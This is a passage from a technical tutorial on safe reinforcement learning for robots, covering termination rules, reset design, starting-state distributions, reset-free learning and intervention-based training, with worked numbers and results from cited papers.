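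$$1+0.99\times(0.5\times 100+0.5\times 0)=50.5\quad\text{if the episode ends at the limit}$$

$$1+0.99\times(0.5\times 100+0.5\times 80)=90.1\quad\text{if it continues}$$

If a short, cautious step is worth 70, the robot takes the short step when a violation ends the episode and the long step when the episode continues. Ending the episode at 30 degrees therefore changes the robot's behaviour at 28 degrees, before any violation. The designer wants this if tilting past 30 degrees spills the robot's load, but not if the limit is only there to save simulation time.

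Because every episode ends by 30 degrees, the critic has no data from beyond that angle, and its values there are extrapolated. A termination flag keeps those values out of the training targets as long as the limit doesn't change. If the designer loosens the limit partway through training, targets near the old limit bootstrap from the extrapolated values. New episodes soon supply data to correct them, and loosening the limit in small steps keeps the critic from extrapolating far in the meantime.

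### Early termination in motion imitation

Much of the evidence on when to end an episode comes from motion imitation, in which a simulated body earns reward for staying close to a recorded movement. In *DeepMimic* (2018), an influential early system, an episode usually ended when the character's torso or head touched the ground, and the character earned no reward for the remaining time. *DeepMimic* argues that without this rule, early training data would mostly show the character "struggling on the ground in vain". The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for policies that were all tested without early termination.

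| Skill | Trained with early termination | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the gaps for the acrobatic skills are large. Without termination, a character could fall over and mime the motion on the ground. Matching the recorded joint orientations accounts for 65% of the imitation reward, and a character can match many of them lying down. Early termination removes both that reward and the useless data, so the table does not show how much each change contributes to the gaps.

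If episodes end at a fall, a character learning a backflip doesn't also learn to get up. *DeepMimic* trains separate get-up skills from their own recordings, and a selector switches to one after a fall. Fall termination also has to suit the motion, so *SFV* (2018), which learns skills from video, switches it off for movements such as rolling.

Newer systems often end an episode when the body drifts too far from the reference, which can happen well before a fall. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated rats, flies and other animals, and ends most episodes because of excessive error in position, orientation or joint angles. The stated aim is to avoid data from unrecoverable states. In *TaskNPoint* (Werner, Demler and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid learns tennis shots from short videos. An episode ends if a tracked body part is more than 0.25 metres below its reference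 height or the torso's orientation error passes 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees. Sideways drift doesn't end an episode, because the robot has to move sideways to reach different balls.

Setting a drift limit assumes that the body can follow the reference, which may explain why two training schedules change the limit in opposite directions. *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum* (2019) takes its references from an optimiser that controls the same simulated character, so the character can perform them. Training starts with a tight limit, ending the episode when the reward on any step falls below 0.75, and gradually loosens it by lowering the threshold to 0.5. Over five runs per character, this schedule beat three fixed thresholds and training without termination on two characters, for which the tight threshold was unstable. On a third, a four-legged wolf,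 the schedule roughly tied with the tight threshold.

By contrast, *KungfuAthleteBot* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference motions from videos of martial artists, and some of them require movements that the robot's motors cannot produce. Strict tracking from the start failed on these motions. Training begins with a loose height limit of 0.5 metres, so that the robot can find its own way of jumping. The limit then tightens to 0.3 metres and returns to 0.5 in the last stage, which adds random variation to the simulated physics.

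### Thresholds from 0.25 to 10 metres

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*, tested the size of the limit directly on a simulated human body with 416 muscles. They compared 17 points on the body with the reference, measuring each relative to the pelvis, and ended the episode if the average error passed a threshold. They usually also ended it if the pelvis was more than 0.5 metres from its reference position.

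The policies were trained on 972 walking, turning and running motions for 2 billion steps and tested on 108 others. Every policy was tested the same way and failed if the average error exceeded 0.3 metres or the pelvis error exceeded 0.5 metres.

| Training threshold | Test motions completed | Average return | Joint-angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 66.1% | 436 | 8.6° |
| 0.5 m | 80.8% | 516 | 7.9° |
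| 1 m | 90.1% | 614 | 6.0° |
| 10 m | 90.4% | 608 | 6.7° |

Tighter thresholds gave higher and steadier returns up to about 100 million steps, after which the order reversed. A designer who compared the settings after the first 5% of training would have picked the wrong threshold. The policy trained with the 0.25-metre threshold also failed to learn fast turns in the available time, perhaps because its early attempts strayed too far and ended before it could practise the rest of the turn.

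The average error on a human-sized body cannot plausibly reach 10 metres, so the setting in the last row effectively disables this rule. The policy may still not have trained on the ground, because Li and colleagues do not specify whether the pelvis limit changed too. If it stayed at 0.5 metres, most falls would still have ended the episode. The result is therefore good evidence for tolerating bad posture but weaker evidence for continuing after a fall. It also fits the *DeepMimic* scores, in which walking hardly depended on early termination.

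The advantage of a loose limit could shrink with longer training. Li and colleagues trained their released policy for almost 16 billion steps with both limits set to 0.5 metres, and it completed 92.6% of the test motions. That figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the test allowed an average error of 0.5 metres and other training settings differed.

For fine-tuning on one difficult motion, Li and colleagues recommend tighter limits, because a policy can otherwise collect reward while skipping the hard part. Suppose the reference for a vertical jump raises the pelvis by 0.4 metres. A policy that swings its arms but stays on the floor never triggers termination if the pelvis may deviate from the reference by 0.5 metres, but with a limit of 0.2 metres, its episode ends partway through the reference jump and it loses all the later reward. Li and colleagues tightened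 the pelvis limit to encourage lift-off, although they report this as practical experience, without a controlled comparison.

### Allowing time to recover

If the deployed robot has to get up after a fall, a drift limit that ends the episode at once leaves it no chance to practise. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stubborn*, make the ending random instead. When a humanoid's height is off by more than 0.25 metres or its orientation by more than 90 degrees, each further step ends the episode with probability 0.005. The expected wait is

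$$\frac{1}{0.005}=200\text{ steps}$$

or 4 seconds at 50 decisions a second. They chose 4 seconds to match the time a physical recovery takes. The wait varies a lot: half of the episodes would end within 2.8 seconds if the robot stayed down, and about 37% would last longer than 4.

Suppose a fallen robot receives no reward until it stands up, and that walking is worth 100 from then on. If standing up takes two seconds, the value of being on the ground is $100\times(0.99\times 0.995)^{100}$, or about 22. If it takes one second, the value rises to 47, so the robot benefits from standing up faster. If every fall ended the episode, both values would be 0.

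Ending the episode with a constant probability at each bad step also means the learner doesn't need to count bad steps, because the value of lying on the ground depends only on the present state. If the episode instead ends after exactly 200 bad steps, that value also depends on how many have already passed, so the learner needs a counter among its observations, as it does for a real deadline.

*Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) limits the cost by reserving each simulated environment for recovery with probability 0.15. In those environments the robot starts in a random pose, and the instability rules cannot end the episode for the first 3 seconds. The others keep the strict rule, so most of the data still come from ordinary tracking. (In *ASE* (2022), an earlier system for animated characters, 10% of episodes begin with the character on the ground.)

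Continuing an episode after a violation helps only if the simulation includes what went wrong. On hardware, Werner and colleagues' humanoid picked up and delivered a box in 12 of 20 attempts. Every failure involved an imperfect grasp, which they link to the lack of recovery training. But their training simulation had no box, so longer episodes would not have let the robot practice picking up a dropped one.

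### A budget of collisions

In robot navigation, a collision usually ends the training episode and moves the robot to a new scene. An untrained robot therefore leaves a narrow passage each time it touches the side, although that is where it most needs practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, keep the robot in the same scene until it has collided $K$ times, reached its goal or run out of time. The critic still treats every collision as a termination.

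The robot steers from laser distance readings and learns with Soft Actor-Critic, which reuses stored transitions. Reaching the goal earns 10, a collision costs 10, and every other step earns a small reward for progress. Here is how one episode with $K=2$ might enter the replay buffer:

| Event | Stored? | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hits a chair | Yes, as a termination | −10 |
| It moves off without another collision | No | None |
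| It drives round the chair | Yes | Reward plus the next state's estimated value |
| It hits a wall, and the scene resets | Yes, as a termination | −10 |

The termination flag removes the estimated value of the next state from the target, so the target for hitting the chair is the full penalty of −10. Without the flag, if the next state had an estimated value of 8 because the robot could still reach the goal, the target would be $-10+0.99\times 8$, or about −2. A robot trained on that target might accept a collision to save time, even though any collision is a failure in the final test.

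If the step after a collision doesn't cause another collision, Wang and colleagues call it a bridge transition and leave it out of the buffer. Storing it would teach the critic to value the position against the chair based on the successful driving that followed, which they don't want because the robot never continues after a collision during testing. If the step does cause another collision, they store it, since it shows a second unsafe action with its own penalty.

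The termination flag already stops any target from using the value of the contact position, so the bridge step could do harm only indirectly. A neural network that learned a high value for touching the chair would probably also raise its estimates for positions a centimetre away. Wang and colleagues tested different budgets but did not test storing the bridge steps, so it is unclear how much leaving them out helps. Without them, the buffer contains no example of successfully moving away from an obstacle from the moment of contact. That is acceptable if every deployed run ends at a collision, but not if the robot has to free itself.

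Over ten training runs of 50,000 steps per method, a budget of two ($K=2$) raised the success rate from 0.93 to 0.96 in the training environment and from 0.74 to 0.80 in an unseen one. The second gain amounts to three more of the 50 test tasks. More impressively, policies with $K=2$ reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than policies with immediate resets, in both environments. The same pattern appeared in a second simulator with 512 environments running in parallel.

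Larger budgets lost this advantage, and with $K=50$ the success rate stayed below that of immediate resets throughout training. A robot wedged against an obstacle can use up a large budget by repeating nearly the same mistake. To address this, Wang and colleagues optionally discard a collision if the robot's heading has changed by less than a set angle, such as 3 degrees, since the previous one. In runs with this filter, a budget of two produced 231 collisions and a budget of 50 produced 5,587, of which the filter discarded 94%. At $K=2$, collisions were under 0.5% of all steps, so the faster learning probably comes more from the extra driving in difficult places than from the collisions.

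The filter also makes the choice of $K$ less important. In the unseen environment, final success rates varied across budgets by 9.4 percentage points without the filter and by 4.6 with the 3-degree version. A designer should follow the filter's written description rather than the printed formula. The formula compares the robot's heading with its heading at the previous time step, so it would discard most head-on crashes, because a robot driving straight hardly turns.

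### Harmless collisions

After a simulated collision, the physics engine leaves the robot touching the obstacle, undamaged, with its sensors aligned and its goal unchanged. A real collision at the task's top speed of 0.5 metres per second might only scuff a wheeled robot's bumper, but it might also knock a sensor out of line, tip over a legged robot or hurt someone. If training then continued, the robot might no longer be in the condition in which it started the episode.

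Wang and colleagues ran trained policies on two wheeled robots and a four-legged one. The policies trained with $K=2$ reached their goals in cluttered rooms where those trained with immediate resets got stuck or collided. These were demonstrations without repeated trials, and no robot learned from collisions on hardware. The results support running the finished policy on a real robot, but not using the training method on one.

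Treating each collision as a termination makes the trained policy less dependent on the simulator's contact physics, because the learning target for a collision includes no reward from after it. Recovery training lacks this protection because a fallen robot's value depends entirely on what it does next. If the simulator doesn't model damage, a violent way of standing up can score as well as a gentle one. *StableMimic* (2026) warns that a fallen humanoid that keeps trying to follow its reference motion can make fast, sweeping movements that endanger the robot and its surroundings.

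Learned fall recovery can work on a real robot. Lei and colleagues' humanoid got up in about 0.7 seconds, and their training penalised jerky knee movements and slipping feet. But recovery speed doesn't measure the load on the joints, so a designer who continues training after falls should keep the torque and impact constraints active while the robot is on the ground.

### Choosing a rule

Whether to continue training after a violation depends on whether the real robot can recover from it, and whether the robot will have to do so once deployed. If it can't recover, because a part has broken or it cannot stand up, the episode should terminate and reset. The robot would learn little from simulating what follows, and doing so would take time from useful practice.

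If the robot can recover from a violation and will have to do so in use, training should continue and later reward should count, with a penalty for the violation itself. This applies to a brief torque spike, a stumble, or a fall by a humanoid that works alone. The time allowed should match how long recovery takes. If falls fill most of the early data, the designer can reserve a share of the episodes for recovery. Alternatively, a separate controller can handle recovery, and the main policy can stop at the handover.

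Some violations are reversible but still end the deployed run, as a collision does in Wang and colleagues' tests. In these cases, the learner should count no reward after the violation, but a simulated robot can stay in the scene and try again. A limit of two attempts is a sensible start. On hardware, the designer should allow the second attempt only if the robot and everything around it can withstand another collision.

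## Designing resets and starting states

After a reset, the next episode has to begin somewhere, and the designer chooses where. Together with the termination rule, that choice decides which states appear in the training data. If $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, the expected number of visits to state $s$ in an episode is

$$\mu(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{P}\big(s_t=s\ \text{and the episode is still running}\ \big|\ s_0\sim\rho,\ \pi\big)$$

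A stricter termination rule removes the state visits that would have come later in the episode, while a wider range of starting states adds visits to states the policy would seldom reach by itself.

### A hazard ten steps away

Suppose a robot starts in a long corridor, ten cells from an open stairwell. It is untrained, so on each step it moves one cell forward or back with equal probability. The episode ends after 20 steps or when the robot falls into the stairwell.

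| Starting distance | Episodes that reach the stairwell |
|---|---|
| 10 cells | 2.7% |
| 5 cells | 26% |
| 1 cell | 82% |
| Random, from 1 to 10 cells | 31% |

In 1,000 episodes, the learner gets about 27 examples of the hazard with the fixed start and about 309 with the random start. Sun and colleagues tried to make up for this kind of shortage by using a recurrent learner in a maze with a fixed start. To get data from beyond the stairwell, the designer would have to start some episodes on the far side or let episodes continue.

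On a physical robot, the random start would also mean 309 falls instead of 27, so this remedy is mostly suited to simulation. Random starts also complicate a cost budget. If a CMDP allows 0.1 falls per episode, the same untrained policy stays within budget from the fixed start but falls three times as often as allowed from the random one. A Lagrangian method should therefore measure cost from the starting states the robot will face in use, even if it trains from others.

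### Where to start an episode

The simplest design draws starting positions at random. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses random starts to collect examples of violations before the main training begins. In its navigation tasks, it repeatedly places a simulated point robot at random and steers it into the nearest obstacle. In two of the tasks, 455 and 778 of the 8,000 recorded steps contained a violation, which is enough to train a critic to predict violations.

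Random starting states work less well for a body with many joints, because the robot would never reach, or could not recover from, most random combinations of posture and speed. In motion imitation, the recorded movement provides better starting states. *DeepMimic* starts each episode at a random point in the recording, so a character learning a backflip sometimes begins in mid-air, already rotating, and can practise the landing before it has learned to jump.

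A reverse curriculum starts the agent next to the goal and moves the start further away as the agent improves. Suppose a robot must choose correctly between left and right ten times in a row, and any mistake ends the episode. From the beginning of the path, a random policy succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. From one step away, it succeeds half the time. If the start moves back one step at a time and the robot remembers each correct choice, it needs about two attempts per step, or 20 in total. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) notes that this approach requires resetting the agent to any state, which a simulator allows.

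For safety, the most useful place to start may be just before an earlier failure. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Nav*, trained a four-legged robot to cross cluttered rooms this way. The simulator keeps the last 100 control steps, about two seconds, including the robot's pose and its joint positions and velocities. When the robot collides:

1. The episode ends with probability $P$, and the robot receives a penalty of 100. Otherwise the episode continues.
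2. If it ends, the next episode starts from the stored state about two seconds before the collision, with probability 0.8. Otherwise the robot gets an ordinary reset.

$P$ starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.5 as the robot gets better at reaching its goals, so the share of collisions that lead to a second attempt at the same obstacle rises from 8% to 40%. Wang and colleagues leave the robot at the obstacle after a collision, but this method returns it to a point where it can still avoid the collision.

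In the hardest rooms, the full method reached the goal in 90% of trials and collided in 5%. Without these restarts, it reached the goal in 83% and collided in 8%. The restarts contributed less than the method's other two parts, a safety layer that corrects velocity commands and a penalty on abrupt commands. Removing those parts lowered success to 74% and 57%, respectively. Chen and colleagues report variation across repeated tests, not repeated training runs, so some of the seven-point gap could be due to chance in training. The version without restarts also lacked the rule that lets some episodes continue after a collision, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting states.

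### A teacher that moves the student to safety

Restarting from a state before a failure still requires the failure to happen first. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, instead use an automatic teacher that moves the learner, or student, out of danger. Each intervention consists of a set of trigger states $\mathcal{D}_i$ and a rule for choosing which safe state the student goes to after entering a trigger state. The teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task.

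Two conditions make this safe. During training, the trigger states must include every unsafe state and surround them completely, so that no single step leads from outside the trigger set to an unsafe state. After training, the teacher is gone, and each former rescue could become a failure. The student's problem therefore limits the expected number of rescues to $\tau_i$ and of violations to $\kappa_i$. If the real task allows $\kappa$ violations, it is enough that

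$$\tau_i+\kappa_i\le\kappa$$

With $\kappa=0.05$ and no violations allowed in training, for example, the student must learn to need at most one rescue in 20 episodes.

The choice of safe state affects learning. In a grid world with icy lakes, a hard reset returned the student to the start whenever it came within one cell of a lake, and students trained only this way never explored enough to reach the goal. A soft reset moved the student back one step. Students trained with soft resets found the goal but stopped improving, because the training environment let them undo mistakes that they could not undo in the real one. The best curriculum began with soft resets and later switched to hard ones. Turchetta and colleagues found it by trying curricula on 30 successive students and adjusting the teacher after each one.

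They also tested a simulated lunar lander, with one intervention that kept the craft in a narrow funnel above the landing pad and another that allowed a wider funnel. The table gives averages over ten students.

| Training | Successful landings in the test | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 90.1% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow funnel only | 72.4% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 81.4% | 3.4 |
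| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 1.6 |

The teacher prevented nearly all the training failures with little loss of performance, but it did not produce a safer policy. Students from the best curriculum failed in 10.5% of test landings, compared with 7.9% for students without a teacher. The rescue also set the craft's velocity to zero, which is easy in a simulator but would require something like a safety harness on a real machine. Sootla and colleagues add that the teacher needs training beforehand, whereas their own method uses simple rules to adjust the safety budget during a single training run.

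### The cost of physical resets

Someone has to pick up a fallen robot, put objects back on the table and check that nothing is broken. A million training steps at 50 steps a second take 5.6 hours of movement. If each reset takes 30 seconds, resetting every 1,000 steps adds 8.3 hours, and resetting every 100 steps adds 83 hours.

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes how often resets occur using $\epsilon$, the probability that any given step returns the robot to a starting state. The expected wait for a reset is therefore $1/\epsilon$ steps. Standard benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. Sharma and colleagues consider a reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps more reasonable for a real robot, which they equate with a visit from a person every few hours to few days.

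Leaving the robot to practise without resets doesn't always work, even if nothing can go wrong. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, a simulated arm had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Without resets, the arm never learned to do this when the ball started out hanging. Once the ball was in the cup, the arm could earn the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it had no incentive to practise catching it again.

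### Learning to return to the start

Leave No Trace solves this by training two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task. The reset policy then tries to bring the system back to a starting state, and its reward is high in states that resemble one. For a walking robot, a starting state is standing upright near the origin. Both policies use an off-policy algorithm, so each can learn from the other's data.

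The reset policy's critic also acts as a safety check. Let $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ and then trying to return. Before the forward policy's action runs, the program checks whether

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)\ge Q_{\min}$$

If $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is too low for a proposed action, the program discards the action and switches to the reset policy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is roughly the probability of getting back. For example, a robot pushing a puck might have a 90% chance of retrieving it after a gentle push and a 20% chance after a hard push towards the table's edge. With a threshold of 0.4, the program allows only the gentle push.

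A critic's estimates can be badly wrong for states the agent has never visited, so the method trains 20 critics from different random starting weights. Suppose three of them assign values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 to a proposed push. A pessimistic rule aborts if any value is below 0.4, so it blocks the push. With the same cutoff, rules based on the average or the highest value allow it. In a small grid world, only the rule based on the highest value explored efficiently. In the larger control tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, but having several critics mattered. With a single critic on the puck task, the agent failed to learn and still needed many manual resets.

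If the reset policy fails $N$ times in a row, the method requests a manual reset. On the puck task, it eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, although it learned somewhat more slowly. On a task where a simulated cheetah runs along a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and earned substantially more reward, perhaps because the cheetah spent so much time at the bottom of the cliff during ordinary training. Raising $N$ from 1 to 4 on the puck task cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter.

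The two policies can also create a reverse curriculum without a simulator that restores arbitrary states. In a peg-insertion task, the forward policy removed the peg and the reset policy put it back. At first the aborts came when the peg was barely out of the hole, so reinserting it was easy. As the reset policy improved, the aborts came later and the peg had to be reinserted from further away. A learner that practised only insertion, starting every episode with the peg outside the hole, never solved the task.

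Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. The method therefore reduces accidents early in training but doesn't prevent them. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. All the experiments were in simulation, where the program can directly check whether the system is back at the start. A physical robot has to infer this from its cameras and other sensors.

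The abort rule also leaves a gap in the data, because rejected actions never run. The forward policy gets no evidence that these actions are bad and may keep proposing them. If the final robot runs without the reset policy's check, it could carry out the actions that the check used to block.

### Reversibility and ergodicity

An irreversible state is one from which the system cannot return to where it started. Such a state may be harmless. For example, a puck that falls on the floor ends the experiment but hurts nobody. A robot that hits a person has caused harm even though it can still drive back to its starting position. A method that only preserves the ability to return therefore needs separate constraints on torque, contact and anything else that causes harm along the way.

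Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, gave this kind of safety a precise form. An environment is ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, so that every mistake is eventually reversible. Many exploration algorithms have guarantees that depend on this, but most physical systems would break before the algorithm had explored much. Requiring certain return is too strict, since there is nearly always some small chance of disaster. They instead require that, if someone recalls the robot at a random time $T$, a single return policy $\pi_r$ can bring it home with probability at least $q$:

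$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad \mathbb{P}\big(\text{reach } s_0\ \big|\ \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r\big)\ \ge\ q$$

Here $\pi_o$ is the exploration policy and $s_0$ is home. The probability covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about how its environment works.

The requirement applies to whole policies because a list of safe states isn't enough. Suppose each crossing of an icy patch has a 1% chance of an irreversible fall, and $q$ is 0.9. A policy that crosses ten times meets the requirement, with a 90.4% chance of no fall, but one that crosses eleven times does not. A list would have to mark the ice as either safe, which would allow too many crossings, or unsafe, which would forbid them all.

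Averaging over the robot's uncertainty can also overstate its chance of getting home. Suppose the only way home is through a door that either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. In the average model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually, but its true chance is 50%.

Checking whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They use the average model but subtract a correction for every uncertain transition. They then find the best return policy and solve a CMDP for the exploration policy. For the door, the correction is 0.5 per attempt, which lowers the estimated chance of getting home to zero. The robot will not go through such a door, so it is safe but may leave much of the building unexplored. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov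 Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives a similar guarantee with less computation for deterministic systems, by expanding outwards from a set of states known to be safe.

### What happens without resets

Irreversible states harm training far more when resets are rare. Suppose a robot arm has a 1 in 10,000 chance on each step of pushing its object out of reach. The object is out of reach in about 5% of the training data if resets come every 1,000 steps, and in about 99% if they come every million. For environments with such states, Sharma and colleagues let the agent request help instead of waiting for the next scheduled reset.

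They also separate two ways of judging a robot that learns without resets. Deployment evaluation asks how good the learned policy is when it starts from the normal starting states. It adds up the shortfall from the best policy over the whole of training:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward from a normal start. Continuing evaluation instead averages the reward that the robot earns while it learns. It suits a cleaning robot whose job is to keep a house clean from the first day, while deployment evaluation suits a robot practising to close a door. To practise, that robot has to open the door again, which earns nothing under continuing evaluation.

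For the ball-in-cup learner, keeping the ball in the cup forever is ideal under continuing evaluation but useless under deployment evaluation. In simulated tasks, Sharma and colleagues found that both ordinary methods and methods designed for reset-free learning performed poorly as resets became rarer, and often got stuck in one part of the environment.

### Automated resets on real robots

A robot can run a reset program instead of learning to reset. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, build these programs for two-armed robots. A person gives feedback on the program once, and the robots reuse it throughout training. In one task, the robot plugs a graphics card into a computer. To reset this task, the program finds the card with a camera, grips it, checks the grip from the motor torque, pulls the card out and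 carries it to a starting position.

Many of these resets start the robot at the hardest part of the task. In pin insertion, each episode starts with the pin already above its hole, so the learner practises the last few centimetres, as at the start of a reverse curriculum. Reaching a near-perfect success rate took more than an hour and a half with one robot and about 40 minutes with eight robots, each with its own coding agent. The robot can retry up to eight times in an episode, so the success rate measures recovery from mistakes as well as precision.

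Exceeding a safety limit on position or movement counts as a failure and triggers an automatic reset. Xiao and colleagues say this can cause "episode termination or truncation", but a designer copying the system should record it as a termination, as with a fall.

A stalled robot may not need a full reset. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a single recorded demonstration to free a robot arm that gets stuck, for instance with a plug jammed against the edge of a socket. Their system, AutoSERL, tracks the point on the demonstration nearest to the robot's hand. If that point moves less than 5 millimetres in 20 steps while the hand is near the object, the system moves the arm back to a safe point, replays the next part of the demonstration and continues the episode.

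A second rule guides the arm back whenever it strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstration. Both rules switch off once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions. On six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and opening a drawer, the trained policy succeeded in all 50 test episodes without help. A similar learner with 20 demonstrations but no interventions succeeded in between 0 and 20 of 50 episodes after the same training time. A version in which a person intervened took about twice as long on two of the three hanging tasks but was slightly faster on the USB task.

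Recovery was essential to these results. On the two insertion tasks, Liu and colleagues removed recovery but kept the rule that guides the arm back to the demonstration. The robot then did worse than it did with no interventions, because the guidance led it to places where it tended to get stuck. Leaving the interventions on for too long also hurt performance. In the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined, partly because the robot came to rely on the corrections. Liu and colleagues expect the method to fail on tasks where things can go wrong in many ways, since one demonstration shows only one way to recover.

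### Staggered resets in parallel simulation

In simulation a reset takes almost no time, but its timing can still cause problems. Designers often run thousands of copies of an environment in parallel and update the policy after a few steps from each. If all the copies start together and their episodes are the same length, each batch contains only one stage of the task. With 200-step episodes and 5 steps per batch, the first batch covers steps 1 to 5 and the fortieth covers steps 196 to 200, after which every copy resets and the cycle repeats.

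This harms on-policy methods such as PPO, which discard each batch after using it. While the learner trains on the end of the task, it forgets the beginning. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) measured the effect in a simple task with these settings. The critic's squared error jumped above 80 each time the copies reset together. Accuracy on each stage of the task averaged 0.21 below its earlier best.

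Their remedy is to divide the copies into groups and start each group at a different point in the episode. In this example, 40 groups start 5 steps apart, so every batch covers the whole task. The critic's error then never exceeded 2.5, and the average loss of accuracy fell to 0.015.

The benefit depends on how many steps each batch includes from each copy. The table shows results for a simulated robot arm stacking cubes in 100-step episodes.

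| Steps per batch | Final reward, together | Final reward, staggered | Steps to 75% success, together | Steps to 75% success, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 35.8 million | 16.2 million |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 18.5 million | 17.2 million |
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 24.1 million | 23.2 million |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 49.6 million | 49.6 million |

Staggering resets more than halved the data needed with 8 steps per batch. It made little difference with 16 or more, and at 100 each batch contains a whole episode. On the cube task, training with synchronised resets stopped getting faster beyond about 1,000 copies, while staggered training kept improving past 6,000.

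On a humanoid walking task, staggering gave almost no benefit. The robots fall at unpredictable times, so the copies end up at different stages of the task even without staggering. Ending episodes at violations therefore has the useful side effect of mixing these stages within each batch. A policy that rarely falls may not produce this mixing, so a designer who is fine-tuning one should stagger the copies from the start.

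## Stopping the robot before a violation occurs

Preventing a violation requires a person or a program to step in while the robot is still safe. The trigger can be the decision of a person watching the robot, a learned estimate of risk, or the robot reaching the edge of a region the designer marked as safe. *Recovery RL* and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) use learned estimates, while *SafeExplorer* uses a fixed region.

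| Trigger | What the robot does next | What the learner records |
|---|---|---|
| A person presses an emergency stop | It stops, and the episode ends | A penalty, plus the estimated value of the next state |
| The estimated risk of an action is too high (*Recovery RL*) | A recovery controller acts, and the episode continues | The action the policy proposed, with the result of the recovery action |
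| An action is riskier than the recovery controller's own (Wagener and colleagues) | The recovery controller takes over | A termination with a reward of −1 |
| The robot leaves a fixed safe region (*SafeExplorer*) | The recovery controller brings it back, and the episode continues | The recovery steps, marked so that they don't count as the policy's own choices |

### Emergency stops

In the main experiments of *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a policy first learns part of the task by copying demonstrations. A simulated expert then stops the policy whenever its action is worse than the expert's best action by more than a set amount. A stop ends the episode and marks the last action as bad, but doesn't show what the robot should have done instead.

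A policy can avoid every stop without doing the task. For example, if the expert stops a simulated lunar lander only when it descends too fast near the ground, the lander can avoid stops by staying in the air. The method in this work, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), therefore uses a reward with two terms:

$$r(s,a)=-e+\omega\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the expert stops the robot and 0 otherwise, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\omega$ is a small weight. The second term favours actions that the starting policy was likely to take, which preserves what it had learned about landing.

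Leaving out the second term, the critic's target for a step that ends in a stop is

$$y=\begin{cases}-e & \text{if the stop is a termination}\\ -e+\gamma V(s') & \text{if the stop is a truncation}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the next state is worth 20, the discount is 0.99, and the penalty for a stop is 1. Without a stop, the target is 19.8. A stop lowers the target by 1, to 18.8, under truncation and by 20.8, to −1, under termination. If the designer removes the penalty, a stop doesn't change the target under truncation but still lowers it by 19.8, to 0, under termination.

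This is why marking stops as terminal made the lander's success rate collapse in the earlier experiment, even though stops carried no penalty. RIFT therefore treats stops as truncations, so that $\omega$ controls the balance between avoiding stops and keeping to the starting policy.

If the expert always stops the robot in a particular state, the critic may have no data from that state, yet truncation relies on an estimate of its value. The same problem arises when falls are recorded as time limits. Truncation is reasonable if the robot could have continued the task. If the stop came too late to prevent a fall, termination is better because there is no later reward to preserve.

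The researchers set $\omega$ to zero to compare RIFT with RLIF, an earlier method that learns only to avoid stops. They also delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps to imitate human reaction time. The table gives the share of landings that succeeded without an expert present.

| Delay | RIFT | Avoiding stops only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 8 steps | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 20 steps | 0.99 | 0.35 |
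| 32 steps | 0.99 | 0.01 |

These results show the benefit of staying close to the starting policy rather than the effect of the termination flag. When a stop is delayed, the penalty falls on a later action than the one that caused the stop, so learning to avoid stops becomes a poor way to learn to land. RIFT's second reward term doesn't depend on when the stop comes.

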